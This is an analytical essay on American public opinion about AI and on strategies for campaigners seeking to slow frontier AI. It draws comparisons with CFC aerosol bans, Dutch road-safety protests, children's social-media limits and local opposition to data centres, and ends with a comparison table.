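Frequent users of AI are less gloomy about it than other people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey conducted in June and July, found that 29 per cent of frequent users expected AI to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. This doesn't prove that using AI reassures people, since those who dislike it are less likely to use it. Adults under 30 also use AI more than those over 65, but are gloomier about it.

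The two groups hardly differed on specific issues. About 57 per cent of each group expected AI to be bad for jobs, and nearly 70 per cent expected it to be bad for privacy. Among frequent users, 63 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Campaigners therefore have no reason to dismiss users as potential supporters.

Most Americans also want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in September, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll that autumn, 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same purpose, and 19 per cent wanted to keep the present pace or speed up (El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء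 الاصطناعي*). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Only a minority supports the pause that PauseAI demands, but a large majority wants at least a slowdown.

Few of these people treat the matter as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June poll of registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. The title overstates the finding, because someone can care about a danger and still vote on the price of food. But a politician who ignores the danger is unlikely to lose that person's vote over it.

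### Spray cans, cars and social media

Earlier campaigners won limits on popular products, usually by letting people keep most of what they liked. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the propellant in many spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Shoppers could still buy deodorant as a roll-on, a pump spray or a can with a different propellant. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in the late 1970s.

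Friends of the Earth later urged shoppers to boycott the remaining CFC products. The campaign did particularly well in Britain, where the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Harrison thinks this helped governments strengthen the ozone treaty in 1990, though he is unsure how much. Refrigerators and foam were harder to change than spray cans, and manufacturers kept using CFCs in them for years after the American aerosol ban.

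Dutch road safety campaigners had no such substitute for the car. In 1971 traffic killed more than 3,000 people in the Netherlands, over 400 of them children. Vic Langenhoff, a journalist whose young daughter had been killed in traffic, wrote an article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"), and a protest group took the name. Its members blocked dangerous streets, sometimes with their children, and gave officials designs for safer ones.

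The group campaigned against the speed of traffic and the layout of streets, but did not ask people to give up their cars, so drivers could support it, particularly if they had children. In 1976 the government gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where drivers must go at walking pace and pedestrians may use the whole road. By 2010 fewer than 20 children a year were dying in traffic, although the country had nearly three times as many cars.

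The protesters deserve only part of the credit. The 1973 oil crisis made politicians keener on bicycles, and new laws on seat belts and drink-driving also saved lives. Road deaths fell in other rich countries too. But the protesters gave Dutch officials a reason to rebuild streets as well as regulate drivers.

Recent limits on social media protect children and leave adults' use largely alone. Since December 2025 Australian law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Some children got round the checks, and researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers. The law could pass despite that doubt partly because most voters had to give up very little.

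AI campaigners can draw three strategies from these cases. One is to oppose future systems while letting people keep the present ones, as PauseAI does. Nothing else can do what frontier AI does, but today's models are a fair substitute for next year's, and few users would miss improvements they had never seen. This strategy is weakest on medicine, where companies can say that a pause would delay cures. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research.

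Campaigners can instead try to protect a particular group, such as children. Even among frequent users of AI, 55 per cent expect it to make children less safe online. Limits on chatbots for children would probably be popular, but a company could obey them all and still build superintelligence.

The remaining strategy is to contest local costs, as the Dutch parents did. For AI, that mostly means opposing data centres.

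### Data centres as a test

*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first count by the research group Data Center Watch, covers two years up to early 2025. It lists $18 billion of American projects as blocked amid local opposition and $46 billion as delayed. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

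Opposition then grew quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of imposing one.

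These totals probably exaggerate what opponents achieved. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out that the first report included many projects held up by permits or changes in regulation. Local groups had not opposed several of the large projects listed as blocked or cancelled. In those cases, the company had withdrawn its plan and proposed a similar data centre nearby.

Electricity is also in short supply. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that power supply, permits and local opposition might delay 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026. Some of the projects that opponents delayed would have been late anyway.

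Even a shortage of data centres might not slow frontier AI much. Companies use them to train models and to serve customers, so a company that ran short could tighten limits on free users before delaying its next model. It could also build abroad. If enough projects failed, computing power would become more expensive everywhere and training would probably suffer, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

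Opposition to data centres does not seem to turn people against AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The anti-nuclear group SANE had a similar problem with parents who joined because of fallout in milk and left once the milk was cleaner.

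On the other hand, people who use AI can oppose data centres without feeling inconsistent. Among Annenberg's frequent users, 60 per cent opposed a local one, almost as many as the 64 per cent of non-users. But Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that two-thirds of people who used AI several times a day supported a local AI data centre. They were a smaller and keener group, 18 per cent of the sample compared with Annenberg's third, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Annenberg's result fits better with the ABC poll, in which 72 per cent of all Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

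That majority included 58 per cent of Republicans. Before the November midterms, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from President Trump's support for data centres, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. The local strategy has given politicians of both parties a reason to oppose the industry, even if it has not slowed AI.

### Rivalry, speed and other differences

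Rivalry between countries mostly works against AI campaigners. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent of Americans thought it important to keep competing with China, though 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in the lead.

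CFCs were easier to restrict because a country could gain by acting alone. Harrison cites figures suggesting that if only the United States had adopted the ozone treaty's limits, it would still have gained about $3.5 trillion from prevented skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. He thinks AI could be similar in theory, if countries are in a "suicide race", but says they don't act as if they believe they are in one.

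Rivalry between companies is less of an obstacle, because a company that fears losing to its competitors may welcome a rule that binds them all.

The speed of AI progress is another disadvantage for campaigners. Protesters occupied the site at Wyhl 48 years before Germany closed its last reactors, and Australia passed its social media law 20 years after Facebook began. AI companies often replace their best models within months, so a law that describes today's systems may be out of date before it takes effect. Rapid progress can also alarm people who had thought the danger was decades away, and public attention can grow in a few weeks, but negotiating a treaty takes longer.

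Campaigners benefit from the small number of frontier developers. A government would have to regulate only a few companies, whereas Dutch officials had to influence millions of drivers. Advanced chips also come from only a few suppliers, who could enforce a limit on everyone else. So far, however, the United States has restricted chip exports to hold back China, not to slow its own companies. The restrictions also give China a reason to develop its own chips, so the supply may not stay this concentrated.

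A trained AI model is easy to copy. It consists of a large set of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. When factories stopped filling spray cans with CFCs, the old cans soon ran out, but nobody can recall weights that a company has published or a thief has stolen. Copying is less of a problem for a pause on future systems, because training a much more powerful model still takes a great deal of computing power, but the pause would have to begin before anyone trained a dangerous model.

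Developers' own warnings make it harder to dismiss campaigners as ignorant of the technology, although Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But the public doesn't much trust the people who run AI companies. In the Washington AI Network survey, 13 per cent trusted them "a lot" to make decisions about AI and 34 per cent did not trust them at all, while 54 per cent had at least some trust in independent scientists. Campaigners might do better to quote those scientists than executives. Executives who warn of danger also have a say in what is done about it. In September several agreed with Trump on voluntary safety measures that created no binding federal rules.

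The industry's election money mostly works against campaigners. Leading the Future, the pro-AI political network, started with many times what Tomorrow Together spent on candidates who favoured regulation. But the industry is not united, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Donations probably matter most when voters are not paying attention, because a candidate then loses little by siding with the donor. Voters pay less attention to superintelligence than to data centres, so donations probably matter more on superintelligence.

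### The cases side by side

No earlier technology had all of these features at once. Social media is the closest match in popularity and in its small number of companies, but no government feared losing a war for lack of it. Autonomous weapons resemble frontier AI in that states compete over them and armies can copy their software, but the public does not use them. GM crops, which Harrison considered the best match in 2023, look less similar now that half of American adults use chatbots.

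The table gives rough judgements about each technology at the time of the campaign. "Makers" means governments for nuclear weapons, and "industry money" includes both lobbying and election spending.

| Case | Public use | Rivalry between states | Pace of change | Few makers | Easy to copy | Insiders warned | Industry money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the atomic bomb, 1945–46 | None | Strong | Fast | Yes | No | Many | Little |
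| Nuclear tests, 1954–63 | None | Strong | Fast | Yes | No | Some | Little |
| Nuclear power | High, with substitutes | Weak | Slow | Yes | No | A few | Some |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | None | Strong | Moderate | Yes | No | Some | Some |
| GM crops in Europe | Low, with substitutes | Weak | Moderate | Yes | Partly | A few | Some |
| Fossil fuels | Very high | Moderate | Slow | No | No | A few | Heavy |
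| Autonomous weapons | None | Strong | Fast | No | Partly | Some | Some |
| CFC aerosols | High, with substitutes | Weak | Slow | Yes | No | A few | Some |
| Cars in the Netherlands | High | Weak | Slow | No | No | A few | Some |
| Children's social media | High | Weak | Moderate | Yes | No | Some | Some |
| Frontier AI | High | Strong | Very fast | Yes | Yes, once trained | Many | Heavy |
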